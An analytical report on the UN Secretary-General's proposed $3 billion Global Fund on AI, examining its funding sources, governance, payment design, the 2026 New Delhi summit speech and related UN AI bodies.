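Many people would put electricity and internet access ahead of AI, since a farmer who can't charge a phone can't use a chatbot. In Africa, 605 million people, or 44 per cent, have no electricity, according to the ONE Campaign's *AI risks making global inequality worse*.

The sums involved partly answer this objection. If donors spent the whole $3 billion on electricity for the 605 million Africans without it, each person's share would be about $5, which would connect very few of them. A small cluster would also take little power from other users, since a hundred chips with their cooling might draw 150 kilowatts, or about 0.2 per cent of Lesotho's present generating capacity. The objection is stronger when applied to staff, because a poor country has few officials who can plan and manage large projects, and those who spend a year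 on an AI strategy are not working on the electricity grid.

AI can also be useful before everyone is online. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that people can reach through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, including tools that work where electricity, computing power and internet access are limited. This recommendation supports spending on skills and local data but weakens the argument for local compute. Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, said developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). The bank has also suggested that the least prepared countries could start with ready-made products such as ChatGPT for individuals and small firms. That would be a much cheaper first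 step than the one Guterres proposed, although the bank adds that countries must adapt AI to local needs to get the most from it.

Another reason not to wait is that governments are already acquiring AI, sometimes as part of other systems. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) assessed 26 countries between 2024 and 2026, and its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) describes how AI enters public services through procurement, suppliers' platforms and programmes in particular sectors. The countries are not a representative sample, but an official who has to sign a contract for an AI system next month needs to understand it now, whatever the state of the electricity grid.

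The objection is therefore persuasive against buying hardware early, but much weaker against spending on training, data and a strategy. Guterres's report would be more convincing if it said how the Fund should divide its money among these.

### Foreign suppliers and ageing chips

Most of what a poor country spends on compute goes abroad, because foreign companies make the chips and own the big cloud services. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports concerns that public spending on compute can strengthen the companies that already dominate AI unless governments design it carefully. Guterres suggested that companies could provide services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". An engineer who learns on one company's cloud may well keep using it after any free credits run out.

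The cluster takes about 30 to 45 per cent of the rough budget above, and some of that would pay local engineers. A larger share of the spending on training, data collection and a national centre would stay in the country. The objection is much more serious for a grant that consists mainly of chips or cloud credits.

Chips also age quickly. UNDP was already calling NVIDIA's A100 "old" in 2024, four years after its launch. But an A100 can still fine-tune small models well, and it can be a big improvement on what people have. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* reports that 95 per cent of members of Zindi, an African online community for data scientists, work on ordinary laptops or with a free Google service. Replacing the chips is a harder problem, because the Fund would support a country for two to four years and the cluster would probably need replacing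 soon afterwards. Guterres expected countries at that point to qualify more easily for development finance, which often means a loan.

Renting avoids the replacement bill but can be expensive. UNDP found that $1,000 a month bought an African developer about two hours a day on an A100, or about $17 an hour. That is a very high price, and a fund that bought time in bulk for many countries should pay less. At $17 an hour, the $22,000 that Microsoft paid for a newer chip would rent an A100 for about 1,300 hours. A busy centre would use those hours in under two months, while a developer using two hours a day would take almost two years. Owners also pay for servers, power and staff, so a country with little demand should usually rent.

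In T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* (2025), Danil Kerimi writes that most poorer countries begin with donor-supported cloud computing, and that calls for their own infrastructure grow later. By then they may find it hard to leave their first supplier. The World Bank advises governments to make sure their systems work with several platforms and providers. The Fund could make this a condition of its grants, for instance by requiring that a country can move its data and fine-tuned models to another cloud, but Guterres did not propose such a rule.

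## July 2025: how the Fund would raise, govern and spend its money

In the United Nations financing report of July 2025, Guterres described seven possible sources of money for the Fund, from ordinary grants to bonds and debt relief, but did not estimate how much any of them would raise. He wrote less about who would run the Fund and control its money.

### Who would run the Fund

Guterres proposed a pooled fund with the usual UN division of labour between an administrative agent and a steering committee. The committee would include donors, UN agencies and "other stakeholders, including representatives of beneficiaries". Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say.

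A ministry in Lesotho that wanted money for a national AI centre would probably first write a proposal with goals, activities and a budget. A technical panel would judge whether the plan could work, the steering committee would approve or refuse it, and the administrator would transfer the money. Guterres wanted the Fund to publish its contributions and decisions and to report on results every year. But he also wrote that it would report its finances "in the aggregate", so unless it also published each grant, outsiders could not tell how much Lesotho had received or which suppliers it had paid.

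Guterres did not say how many seats donors and recipients would have, whether a large donor's vote would count for more, or whether a technical panel could block a project the committee wanted. Elsewhere in the same report he suggested a "multi-stakeholder board with balanced representation", which sounds more favourable to recipients than a committee of donors and agencies with some others added. He also said development banks might help govern the Fund.

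Guterres's outline would fit either of two very different voting arrangements used by existing health funds. Unitaid, which helps bring new medicines and tests to poorer countries, has 11 voting board members, according to its *Audited financial statements* (2025). Seven represent individual governments, two represent civil society, one represents foundations, and one represents all the countries of Africa. At the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a donor group has ten votes, and recipient governments and civil society together have another ten. A contested decision needs two thirds of each group, so the recipients' side can block it.

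Guterres suggested that the Fund could have a limited life, with clear goals and an exit strategy for when it had met them. *The problem with 'zombie funds'* (Chase-Lubitz, 2026) gives good reason for this, describing underfunded global funds that linger for years without delivering results. However, the plan would require a way to tell whether the Fund had met its goals, and Guterres set no measurable threshold for minimum irreducible AI capacity.

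### Grants from governments and foundations

Guterres expected voluntary grants from governments and philanthropies to be the "backbone" of the Fund. Grants suit countries in tier 0, which could not repay a loan. He wanted donors to give according to their capacity but proposed no formula for each donor's share.

But many of these donors are cutting aid. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria collects pledges for three years at a time. At its latest pledging summit, it raised $11.4 billion of an $18 billion target, according to fundsforNGOs News, with France, Japan and the European Commission still to commit. The United States pledged $4.6 billion, down from $6 billion, on condition that other donors gave $2 for every $1 it gave. The others had pledged $6.8 billion by then, enough to release only $3.4 billion of the US pledge.

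France later cut its contribution to €660 million, from €1.596 billion in the previous period. ONE (2026), an anti-poverty campaign group, calls this the deepest cut by any donor country. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* that the health fund was $5.36 billion short by October. That shortfall is larger than the $3 billion Guterres hoped to raise for AI.

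A new AI fund would seek money from many of the same governments that fund HIV treatment, and its case is less urgent than that for drugs patients need every day. But it would seek much less money, and some governments might pay from technology or trade budgets. Guterres cited the pressure on public budgets as a reason to look for other sources of funding.

### A share of technology transactions

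The most unusual of these sources was a voluntary contribution from a consortium of large technology platforms. Its members would donate a small percentage of the value of "relevant technology transactions", for example 0.01 to 0.05 per cent, or 10 to 50 cents on a $1,000 purchase. Guterres thought customers and shareholders would barely notice.

Even so, raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion of company transactions at the lower rate, about what the United States economy produces in a year, or $6 trillion at the higher rate. Spread over four years, that is $7.5 trillion or $1.5 trillion a year. A company with $100 billion of relevant transactions a year would give between $10 million and $50 million, so the Fund would need between 60 and 300 such annual gifts.

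Guterres did not define a relevant transaction. It could be the purchase of an app, a monthly cloud bill or anything people buy through an online marketplace. The choice affects the cost to companies as well as the yield. A cloud company keeps a customer's whole bill, so 0.05 per cent of the bill is 0.05 per cent of its revenue. A payment company that keeps only 0.5 per cent of each payment would give up a tenth of its revenue at the same rate. The consortium would also have to decide whether a purchase that passes through a marketplace and a payment company counts once or twice.

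Guterres suggested similar contributions from digital asset exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrencies, and from other blockchain services. He gave no rate, but a contribution of 0.01 per cent would raise $100 million on $1 trillion of trades. The income would rise and fall with the cryptocurrency market, which makes it a poor way to pay engineers' salaries. If an exchange passed the cost on, its customers could trade elsewhere. Guterres argued that the industry was a suitable donor because many blockchains, like AI, use a lot of computing power, but this gives an exchange little reason to pay. He acknowledged that money from this source would need strict financial safeguards.

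### The airline ticket levy

Guterres suggested that the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid could inspire the transaction contribution. He called the charge successful and wrote that it had raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. That is about $130 million a year. At that rate, raising $3 billion would take almost 23 years.

The charge was also compulsory wherever governments levied it. France introduced it on 1 July 2006. According to the Leading Group's *Information sheet on the airline-ticket levy* (2023), passengers paid between €1 and €10 on a European flight and between €4 and €40 on a long-haul one, depending on their class of travel. The civil aviation authority collected the money and sent it to a development account outside the general budget. The levy raised between €162 million and €175 million a year. Most of the money went to Unitaid, and some went to repay vaccine bonds.

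Eight other countries, including Chile, South Korea and Mali, adopted similar levies. Brookings (2016) describes them as domestic taxes that governments agreed to coordinate, since no global authority had the power to collect a global tax. Guterres acknowledged that his fund would rely on donations instead of taxes. He also mentioned universal service funds, which many countries use to extend telephone and internet networks, but governments usually require telecoms companies to pay into those.

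The levy does support his view that a tiny charge can be harmless, since France's Court of Audit found no loss of air traffic or aviation jobs. The airlines' trade association, IATA, still argued in *Solidarity Tax* that airlines and passengers should not have to pay for social programmes unrelated to aviation. Airlines had to pay the levy anyway, whereas a technology company could refuse Guterres's request.

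Even a compulsory levy proved less dependable than Guterres implied. Since 1 March 2025, four months before the date of his report, France has sent the first €270 million from its air-ticket levy to transport infrastructure and the rest to the general state budget, according to the French Ministry of Ecology's *Instructions for drawing up the "solidarity rate" declaration* (2026). France has also raised the levy, and an economy passenger on a European flight now pays €7.40, compared with €1 in 2006. In April 2025, deputies from left and right proposed a bill to restore the levy's link to development. Their *Proposition de loi organique* (Gouffier Valente, Duby-Muller and colleagues, 2025) quoted President Emmanuel Macron's promise, made less than a year earlier, to preserve it come what may.

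Unitaid now depends much more on yearly budget decisions. Health Policy Watch's *Unitaid's Opaque Leadership Search Advances Amid Plunging Budgets, Calls for Reform* reports that France moved €738 million from the ticket tax and a tax on financial transactions into its general budget. France remains Unitaid's largest donor, with at least €150 million committed for 2026 to 2028. But in July 2026, Unitaid expected to raise only $140 million of its $300 million target for the year.

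### Two voluntary attempts

Unitaid also tried asking for donations. In 2010 a foundation it had created launched MassiveGood, which let travellers add at least $2 when they booked a flight, hotel room or car. Analysts expected it to raise between $600 million and $1 billion in four years, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on 'MASSIVEGOOD', Innovative Health Financing Initiative*. It raised less than $300,000 and cost nearly $20 million, according to KFF's *Campaign To Elicit Donations For Health Projects From Airline Travelers Winds Down*. In PhocusWire's *MassiveGood charity project axed*, the foundation's managing director blamed an unknown brand and poor communication with travel agencies. The comparison with AI is loose, since Guterres would have to persuade only a few companies rather than millions of travellers.

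The UN's Cali Fund for biodiversity, which began operating in February 2025, is much closer to what he had in mind. It asks companies that profit from genetic data taken from nature to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. The Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) says this applies to companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The rates are indicative, and no company has to pay.

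By October 2026 the Cali Fund had received $7,085 from three companies, and two others had pledged a further $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Its designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. In June 2026, Makowska Curran (2026), of the London School of Economics, estimated that it could collect about $0.9 billion a year under "realistic voluntary uptake". Any estimate of what technology companies would give voluntarily deserves similar caution.

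There are several explanations for the poor result. Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, told AFP that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Other companies are unsure what they would be paying for. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on* points out that governments have not agreed on a definition of the genetic data in question. A pharmaceutical industry federation argues that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data.

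Guterres's plan has some advantages over the Cali Fund. Its rates are lower, and if a consortium of rivals all agreed to pay, none would be at a disadvantage. Companies that sell AI might also gain customers in the countries the Fund helps. But "relevant technology transactions" is at least as vague as the Cali Fund's definition of genetic data, and companies outside the consortium would still pay nothing.

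Running a fund also costs money, even when the fund is nearly empty. The Cali Fund's steering committee met twice in 2025 and adopted rules of procedure, but the fund couldn't afford its own secretariat and borrowed staff from the UN's biodiversity office. At the UN biodiversity conference in October 2026, the president's draft decision, published as CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the same indicative rates and proposed a working group to develop the scheme further.

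### AI development bonds

A bond lets donors spend money now and pay for it later. Guterres took the idea from the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which raises money for Gavi, the vaccine alliance.

1. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay fixed amounts over 10 to 20 years.
2. The World Bank, as treasury manager, uses the pledges to back bonds, which investors buy.
3. Gavi receives the proceeds at once and spends them on vaccination.
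4. The governments' yearly payments go to repay the investors, with interest.

The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years, according to Guterres. But they only bring forward money that governments have already promised, and donors must also cover the interest. To raise $3 billion immediately at an assumed 4 per cent interest, donors would pay about $370 million a year for ten years, or $3.7 billion in total.

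The model depends on the legal obligation. Investors accept a low return because they are confident that governments such as France and the United Kingdom will pay. A non-binding summit promise would not reassure them. Governments could still join voluntarily, which fits the General Assembly's request for voluntary options, but a later parliament could not easily back out. The donors now cutting their contributions to health funds may not want to bind themselves for a decade.

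Spending early also makes more sense for vaccines than for much of what an AI fund would buy. A child vaccinated this year is protected for years, and fewer other children catch the disease. Chips bought this year may need replacing in five years, when donors would still have at least five years of payments left. Guterres thought bonds particularly suitable for data centres because of their "long-term benefits". That is reasonable for the buildings and power supply, but much less so for the processors. Elsewhere in the report he wrote that bonds could pay for national strategies and institutions, which need far less cash at the start.

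Guterres suggested that the Fund should be time-limited. A bond could last much longer, because a separate body could go on collecting from donors and repaying investors after the Fund had closed.

### Development banks, debt relief and private investors

The other three sources would mostly bring money to a country alongside the Fund, without adding to the Fund's own account. With co-financing, the Fund would give a grant and a development bank would add a loan, which would not increase the Fund's $3 billion. A country might receive a $10 million grant and a $30 million loan for the same project, giving it $40 million to spend and $30 million to repay.

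Development banks have experience with infrastructure, and the largest also lend to poor countries on easy terms. But a small grant attached to a large loan could tempt a tier 0 government to borrow for a data centre it does not need. The banks would also have to work differently. NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* argues that large-scale use of AI requires them to fund suitable applications, data systems and computing at the same time, through ministries that rarely plan together.

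In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of a country's debt, and the country agrees to spend an equivalent amount on AI. Suppose a government owes a creditor $50 million, due in ten yearly payments. The creditor cancels the debt, and the government puts $5 million a year into training and a national AI centre. This helps a government that was going to repay, since the money now stays at home. A government that would have defaulted gains much less, because it takes on a new yearly expense in place of a debt it would not have paid. The swap also commits to AI money that might have been better spent on health or education. And the country may still struggle to pay for imported chips, which it usually has to buy in dollars.

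Guterres also mentioned wider debt restructurings in which several creditors would offer relief together. He said all such swaps would need safeguards to keep a country's debt sustainable.

Blended finance uses public money to make private investment less risky. For example, if a local company that develops software for clinics needed $5 million, a public funder could agree to bear the first $1 million of any loss. Private investors may then provide money they would otherwise have kept. Guterres also suggested that international institutions could buy bundles of loans that local banks had made to AI projects. The banks would get their cash back early and promise to lend it to more such projects.

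He expected this last source to become viable only after a country had reached the minimum, because it depends on companies that can earn a return. For tier 0 countries, that leaves grants, bonds that donors repay, and debt relief where a willing creditor exists. In the T20 South Africa policy brief, Kerimi suggests another option, in which funders promise in advance to buy a certain amount of computing. Such a promise could give a supplier enough certainty to invest, though someone would still have to pay for the computing.

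### Paying for results

Guterres described two ways the Fund could pay out money. A traditional grant would finance an agreed plan and budget, which he thought would give tier 0 countries predictability. A performance-based grant would release money as a country met agreed targets. His model for the second was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. That is about $2.8 billion a year, roughly the AI fund's entire upper target.

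The AI fund could reuse much of the health fund's procedure. In each country, a committee of national representatives designs the programme, and a panel of independent experts reviews it. The health fund then pays according to results, while local monitors and an independent inspector general check how recipients use the money. For the AI fund, the national committees could include universities and local software companies as well as ministries. The expert panel could reject a proposed data centre that was likely to have too few users.

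The payment targets are harder to copy. A clinic can count the people who take HIV drugs, and a blood test shows whether the treatment is working. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* that supported countries put over a million more people on HIV treatment. Even in health, broader results are less certain. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria says in *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026) that it has helped save 72 million lives since 2002. That total has to be an estimate because nobody can count deaths that did not happen.

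AI capacity has no measure as clear as the number of patients on treatment. For debt swaps, Guterres suggested milestones such as a minimum of compute, a set number of trained AI professionals, or a national strategy by a certain date. An inspector could check all of these, but a ministry could meet them without building much capacity, by hiring foreign consultants to write a strategy, sending 500 people on a short course and buying chips that stand idle. The five tiers would not help either, because they have no cut-off points to show when a country has moved up.

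Measures of actual use would be better. The Fund could check how many hours a cluster runs, how often a Sesotho model answers new test questions correctly, or how many farmers still use an advice service after six months. These measures take longer to collect, and a ministry cannot control all of them. For example, farmers may stop using a good service because mobile data has become too expensive.

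Strict payment by results would also be hardest on the countries the Fund is meant for, because a government with no spare cash cannot buy computers first and claim the money back later. A sensible compromise would be to pay most of a grant in advance and the rest once independent evaluators had confirmed that people were using what it bought. Guterres wanted evaluators to follow projects in real time and the annual report to cover changes in AI use, but he did not say how much of any grant should depend on these findings.

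### A platform for funders and an exchange for services

Guterres expected a lot of money for AI capacity-building to bypass the Fund, whatever its size. He therefore proposed a coordination platform where governments, foundations and development banks would share their plans. The platform would not finance any projects, and each funder would keep control of its own money.

The main donors might meet every quarter to compare upcoming commitments. They could also agree on common principles, keep a list of projects that need money, and measure results in the same way. If a foundation and a development bank both planned to record speech in the same language, they could find out in time to share the work. The platform could also identify countries that nobody was helping. Guterres calculated that even if a fund announced for Africa reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might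 still not cover 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

The platform would be cheap and could start before the Fund existed. Guterres reported growing interest among funders and said similar arrangements had been useful in health and climate. But the platform could not make anyone act on its findings. A donor could learn that a small island state was receiving nothing and still give its money to a larger trading partner.

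The second companion proposal was a system for matching in-kind contributions with the countries that need them. If a university in Lesotho asked for computing time and a course on fine-tuning models, the system could match it with a cloud company willing to supply the time below the market price and a foreign university willing to teach the course. Countries would have to request help themselves, in line with their national AI strategies, so they should receive fewer donations they can't use. National centres in Guterres's proposed capacity network could help arrange the exchanges.

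The Advisory Body had counted in-kind contributions as part of the Fund's income. Guterres's separate system for them would make it easier to see how much cash the Fund had. But he did not say how to value computing credits, or what a university should do with its project when the credits ran out.

### Company money and company influence

A company that gives voluntarily can stop giving, or refuse to start until it gets better terms. Something like this seems to have happened with the Cali Fund. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, report that a pharmaceutical industry group lobbied to weaken the fund's terms and called for a "radical rethink" of its rationale. Pharmaceutical companies had paid almost nothing into it. A researcher involved in the negotiations suggested in Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation*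 that industry bodies did not want to set a precedent for how much companies should pay.

The danger is greater for AI, because the donors could also be the suppliers. A cloud company with a seat on the steering committee might oppose a rule that made it easy for recipients to switch providers. Kerimi warns that if all the money goes to the largest cloud companies, little will remain for local businesses and public institutions.

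Guterres anticipated this objection. Technical panels would be independent, civil society would have a voice through the advisory group, and the public could see contributions and decisions. He also wanted the process to avoid an "undue preponderance of commercial interests". These safeguards would make obvious favouritism easier to spot and harder to defend. However, he did not define "undue" or propose a rule to stop a supplier from voting on purchases of its own products.

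Such rules are not hard to write. The Cali Fund's steering committee agreed on conflict-of-interest guidelines in its first year. Unitaid has no company on its board, and the private sector has one of the 20 votes at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Companies can therefore contribute knowledge and money to a fund without controlling its decisions.

If technology companies provided most of the Fund's $3 billion, the committee would have to take their wishes seriously even if they had no seats on it. Large government donors can apply the same pressure, as the United States did with its matching condition. The best protection is probably a wide range of donors, so that the Fund could survive losing any one of them. Guterres did not propose a limit on any single donor's share.

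## February 2026: the speech in New Delhi

Guterres called for the Fund at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of AI summits held by governments, after Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. UN News noted that it was the first in the global South. The United Nations' *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI* reported that the organisers expected more than 20 heads of state and over 60 ministers. The heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also came, so many of the people who could have paid for the Fund were at the summit.

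Two weeks before his speech on 19 February, Guterres told reporters that he would explain the UN's new scientific panel and its new forum on AI, and "hopefully" how to win more support for capacity-building in developing countries. He covered the topics in that order.

### The Scientific Panel

In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres (2026) began by saying that neither a handful of countries nor "the whims of a few billionaires" should decide the future of AI. He then praised the General Assembly for two steps it had taken in 2025: creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and launching the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact. They settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the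 establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. They can consult outside experts and write short briefs on particular subjects. Once a year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can therefore report how much of the world's computing power sits in two countries, or what researchers have found about training programmes, but they cannot tell governments to set up a fund.

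The Assembly gave the Scientific Panel no power to write rules and no money to distribute. Its members do not represent their governments and so cannot commit them to anything. The Advisory Body of 2023 and 2024 also lacked power over governments, but its job was to recommend policies, including the Fund. Guterres explained the difference to the Panel's new members at their first meeting: "Their work was policy-oriented. Yours is scientific" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

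The Assembly's resolution also restricted the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. Guterres seemed to overlook this on 4 February, when a journalist asked him about the use of AI in Gaza. He replied that the "weaponization of AI" was a major concern and that he hoped the Scientific Panel would clarify what was happening (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

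He had submitted his list of 40 names that day, after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications. The Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same institution, and no UN employees. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must continue to do so while they serve. The members' fields include machine learning, public health, cybersecurity and child development. According to IISD, a sustainable development research institute, they come from countries including Nigeria, Pakistan, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and two each are from Germany and the United States.

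The Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Scientific Panel on 12 February, a week before the speech. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from Paraguay and the United States. The United States considered the panel an overreach by the UN. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. China's representative asked the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". They could do so by studying what poorer countries lack, but they still could not endorse a particular way of funding capacity-building.

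The members held their first meeting online in March. One of their two co-chairs is Maria Ressa, a Nobel laureate, according to UN News' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026). The Assembly required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Assembly told Guterres to support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources" and encouraged outside donors to help. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates a small secretariat with staff from Gill's office, ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. At the press conference, fifteen days before Guterres asked for $3 billion, a South African reporter pointed out that the UN was talking about running out of money by July and asked how it could support the Scientific Panel at all. Guterres said that members had to pay their dues and that he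 had no doubt funding would be found.

### The Global Dialogue and human oversight

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss how to govern AI. The Scientific Panel presents its report there. The first session was due in Geneva in July 2026 and the second in New York in 2027. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a non-binding summary of each session. After the second session, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue in their present form.

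Guterres told the summit that the first session would let countries align their efforts, uphold human rights, prevent misuse and make progress on "common safety measures". He argued that these would be good for business as well as safety. If two countries accept the same safety test, for example, a company can test its product once and sell it in both. At a side event the next day, he warned that without a common scientific baseline, regions would adopt incompatible policies and technical standards. This would "raise costs, weaken safety, and widen divides", according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026).

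He also called for guardrails to preserve "human agency, human oversight – and human accountability". He did not explain these terms in the main speech, but at the side event he asked for meaningful human oversight of every high-stakes decision, naming justice, healthcare and credit. He said people should be able to understand a decision, challenge it and get an answer, and that an organisation should never shift its responsibility onto an algorithm.

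Under Guterres's terms, if a bank used AI to assess loan applications, an employee with the authority to overrule the system would have to consider each refusal. The applicant would have to be able to find out the reason and appeal. An employee who approved 500 recommendations a day without reading them would provide little protection. Effective oversight takes trained staff and time, and a country with few officials who understand AI will find it hard to provide. The Fund's spending on skills could help, though Guterres did not make that connection.

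### The call for the Fund

Guterres spent about 90 words of the speech on the Fund. He said that without investment, many countries would be "logged out of the AI age". He said he was "encouraged by the General Assembly" and called for a "Global Fund on AI" to "build basic capacity in developing countries". He listed what it would build: "Skills, data, affordable computing power, and inclusive ecosystems." He set a target of $3 billion.

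In his New Delhi speech, Guterres did not name a donor, a deadline, a host institution or a first contribution. He did not say how much should come from governments and how much from companies, or whether in-kind contributions such as computing credits would count towards the target. The 2025 financing report gave options for some of these questions, but he did not say which he had chosen. Even a small first pledge would have shown other donors that somebody was already willing to pay.

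The Assembly's encouragement consisted only of its 2024 request for financing options. Eight weeks after Guterres answered that request in a UN report, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which put gaps in AI capacity on the agenda of the Global Dialogue, but "with a view to leveraging existing" UN and other mechanisms. The resolution did not mention a Global Fund for AI, although it was an obvious opportunity for governments that wanted to encourage one.

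The $3 billion figure predated the speech. On the summit's opening day, three days earlier, the United Nations had described Guterres's proposal as a voluntary fund "of up to $3 billion" for nearly 90 countries at risk. The United Nations' *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* (2026) later reported that he had "renewed" his call. In 2025, $3 billion had been the top of a range that started at $1 billion, and the money was to support countries for two to four years. In New Delhi he dropped both the lower figure and the period, which made $3 billion the target. Pledges of $1.2 billion would fall within the 2025 range but meet only 40 per cent of the new target.

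The fund's purpose was also less specific in the speech. The 2025 report concentrated on tier 0, the countries with the least AI capacity, while the speech referred to "developing countries", which in UN usage can include Brazil and India. Guterres did not make clear which countries would receive the money. The 2025 list of basic needs had included a national AI strategy and international collaboration. He may have meant "inclusive ecosystems" to cover these, but he did not define the phrase, and it could equally mean support for start-ups or better internet access.

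Immediately after discussing the Fund, Guterres thanked governments for responding to his call for a network of national centres for AI capacity-building, but he had no similar response to the Fund to report.

Some press coverage was more specific than the speech about who should pay. An AFP report in Malay Mail, *UN chief warns AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few billionaires'* (2026), said that Guterres had called on "tech tycoons" to support the Fund, though he did not directly ask anyone. The reading is understandable, since he had just criticised billionaires and went on to compare the Fund's $3 billion target with a technology company's revenue. But readers of the report could easily have concluded that companies were supposed to pay for everything, when his 2025 plan relied mainly on grants from governments and foundations.

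### One per cent of a tech company's revenue

To show that the target was affordable, Guterres said that $3 billion was less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of "a single tech company", which he did not name. The claim is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion.

Amazon passes easily, since $3 billion is about 0.4 per cent of its $797 billion in sales for the year to September 2026, the sum of the quarterly figures in Amazon (2026). The share was much the same when Guterres spoke, as Amazon's sales in 2025 were about $717 billion. Apple also passes, since $3 billion is 0.6 per cent of its $479 billion in revenue for the financial year to September 2026 (Apple, 2026).

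For other very large technology companies at the time, $3 billion was more than 1 per cent of annual revenue. It was about 1.1 per cent of Microsoft's revenue of about $282 billion in the financial year to June 2025, the last complete one before the speech, and about 1.5 per cent of Meta's revenue of about $201 billion in 2025.

For a company that specialises in developing AI, $3 billion is a much larger share of revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, was about $50 billion in late November 2026, and $3 billion is 6 per cent of that. Guterres said "tech company", not "AI company", so he was not wrong, but an audience at an AI summit could easily have missed the difference. Even for Amazon, the comparison holds only because the company sells so many other things. Its cloud division, which rents out computing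 power for AI and much else, had annualised sales of $184 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $3 billion is 1.6 per cent of that.

Comparing the $3 billion with revenue also makes it look smaller than comparing it with profit, because most revenue goes on costs. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon made an operating profit of $79.5 billion on sales of $584 billion, and $3 billion is almost 4 per cent of that profit.

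The comparison is fairer when applied to the whole industry, because nobody expected one company to pay the entire sum, or to pay it every year. Spread over four years, $3 billion is $750 million a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of Amazon's annual sales and 1.5 per cent of OpenAI's. Several large companies together could afford that without much difficulty.

Companies may not want to contribute. If Amazon gave 0.05 per cent of all its sales, the highest rate Guterres had suggested for technology platforms in 2025, the Fund would receive about $400 million a year. No company has given the Cali Fund close to that much.

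Guterres gave companies one reason to pay, calling the sum a small price for spreading AI in a way that "benefits all – including the businesses building AI". But a company that gave nothing would also gain from the larger market.

### Clean power for data centres

Guterres listed what AI could do for medicine, education, food and public services. He then said that as AI's demand for energy and water grew, data centres and their supply chains had to switch to clean power and should not shift the costs onto vulnerable communities. He set no date for the switch and did not say what counted as clean.

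He was more precise in London on 23 June, when he launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. He asked major AI companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprints of their systems and to power all their data centres with renewable energy by 2030 (United Nations University, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative*, 2026). He repeated both requests at an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Guterres, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, 2026). He also asked governments to follow countries, chiefly China, that require data centres to use more renewable power every year. Governments can enforce such a rule, but companies are free to ignore the Secretary-General's requests.

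The change from "clean" to "renewable" makes the demand considerably harder to meet. Fortune (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that coal supplies about 30 per cent of the electricity data centres use, renewables 27 per cent, natural gas 26 per cent and nuclear power 15 per cent. Nuclear plants emit very little carbon while running, and counting them as clean brings the clean share to about 42 per cent, but nuclear power is not renewable. Many AI companies are turning to gas or promoting nuclear power for new projects, according to The Standard's *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs*.

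Demand is also growing quickly. According to a UN University study reported by Euronews, data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025 and will use nearly 3 per cent by 2030, with AI's energy use doubling in four years. If data centres now use 100 units of electricity, 27 of them renewable, and their use doubles by 2030, the renewable supply would have to grow from 27 units to 200, more than sevenfold, to meet all of it. Fortune cites a forecast that renewables will meet only half of the demand over the next five years.

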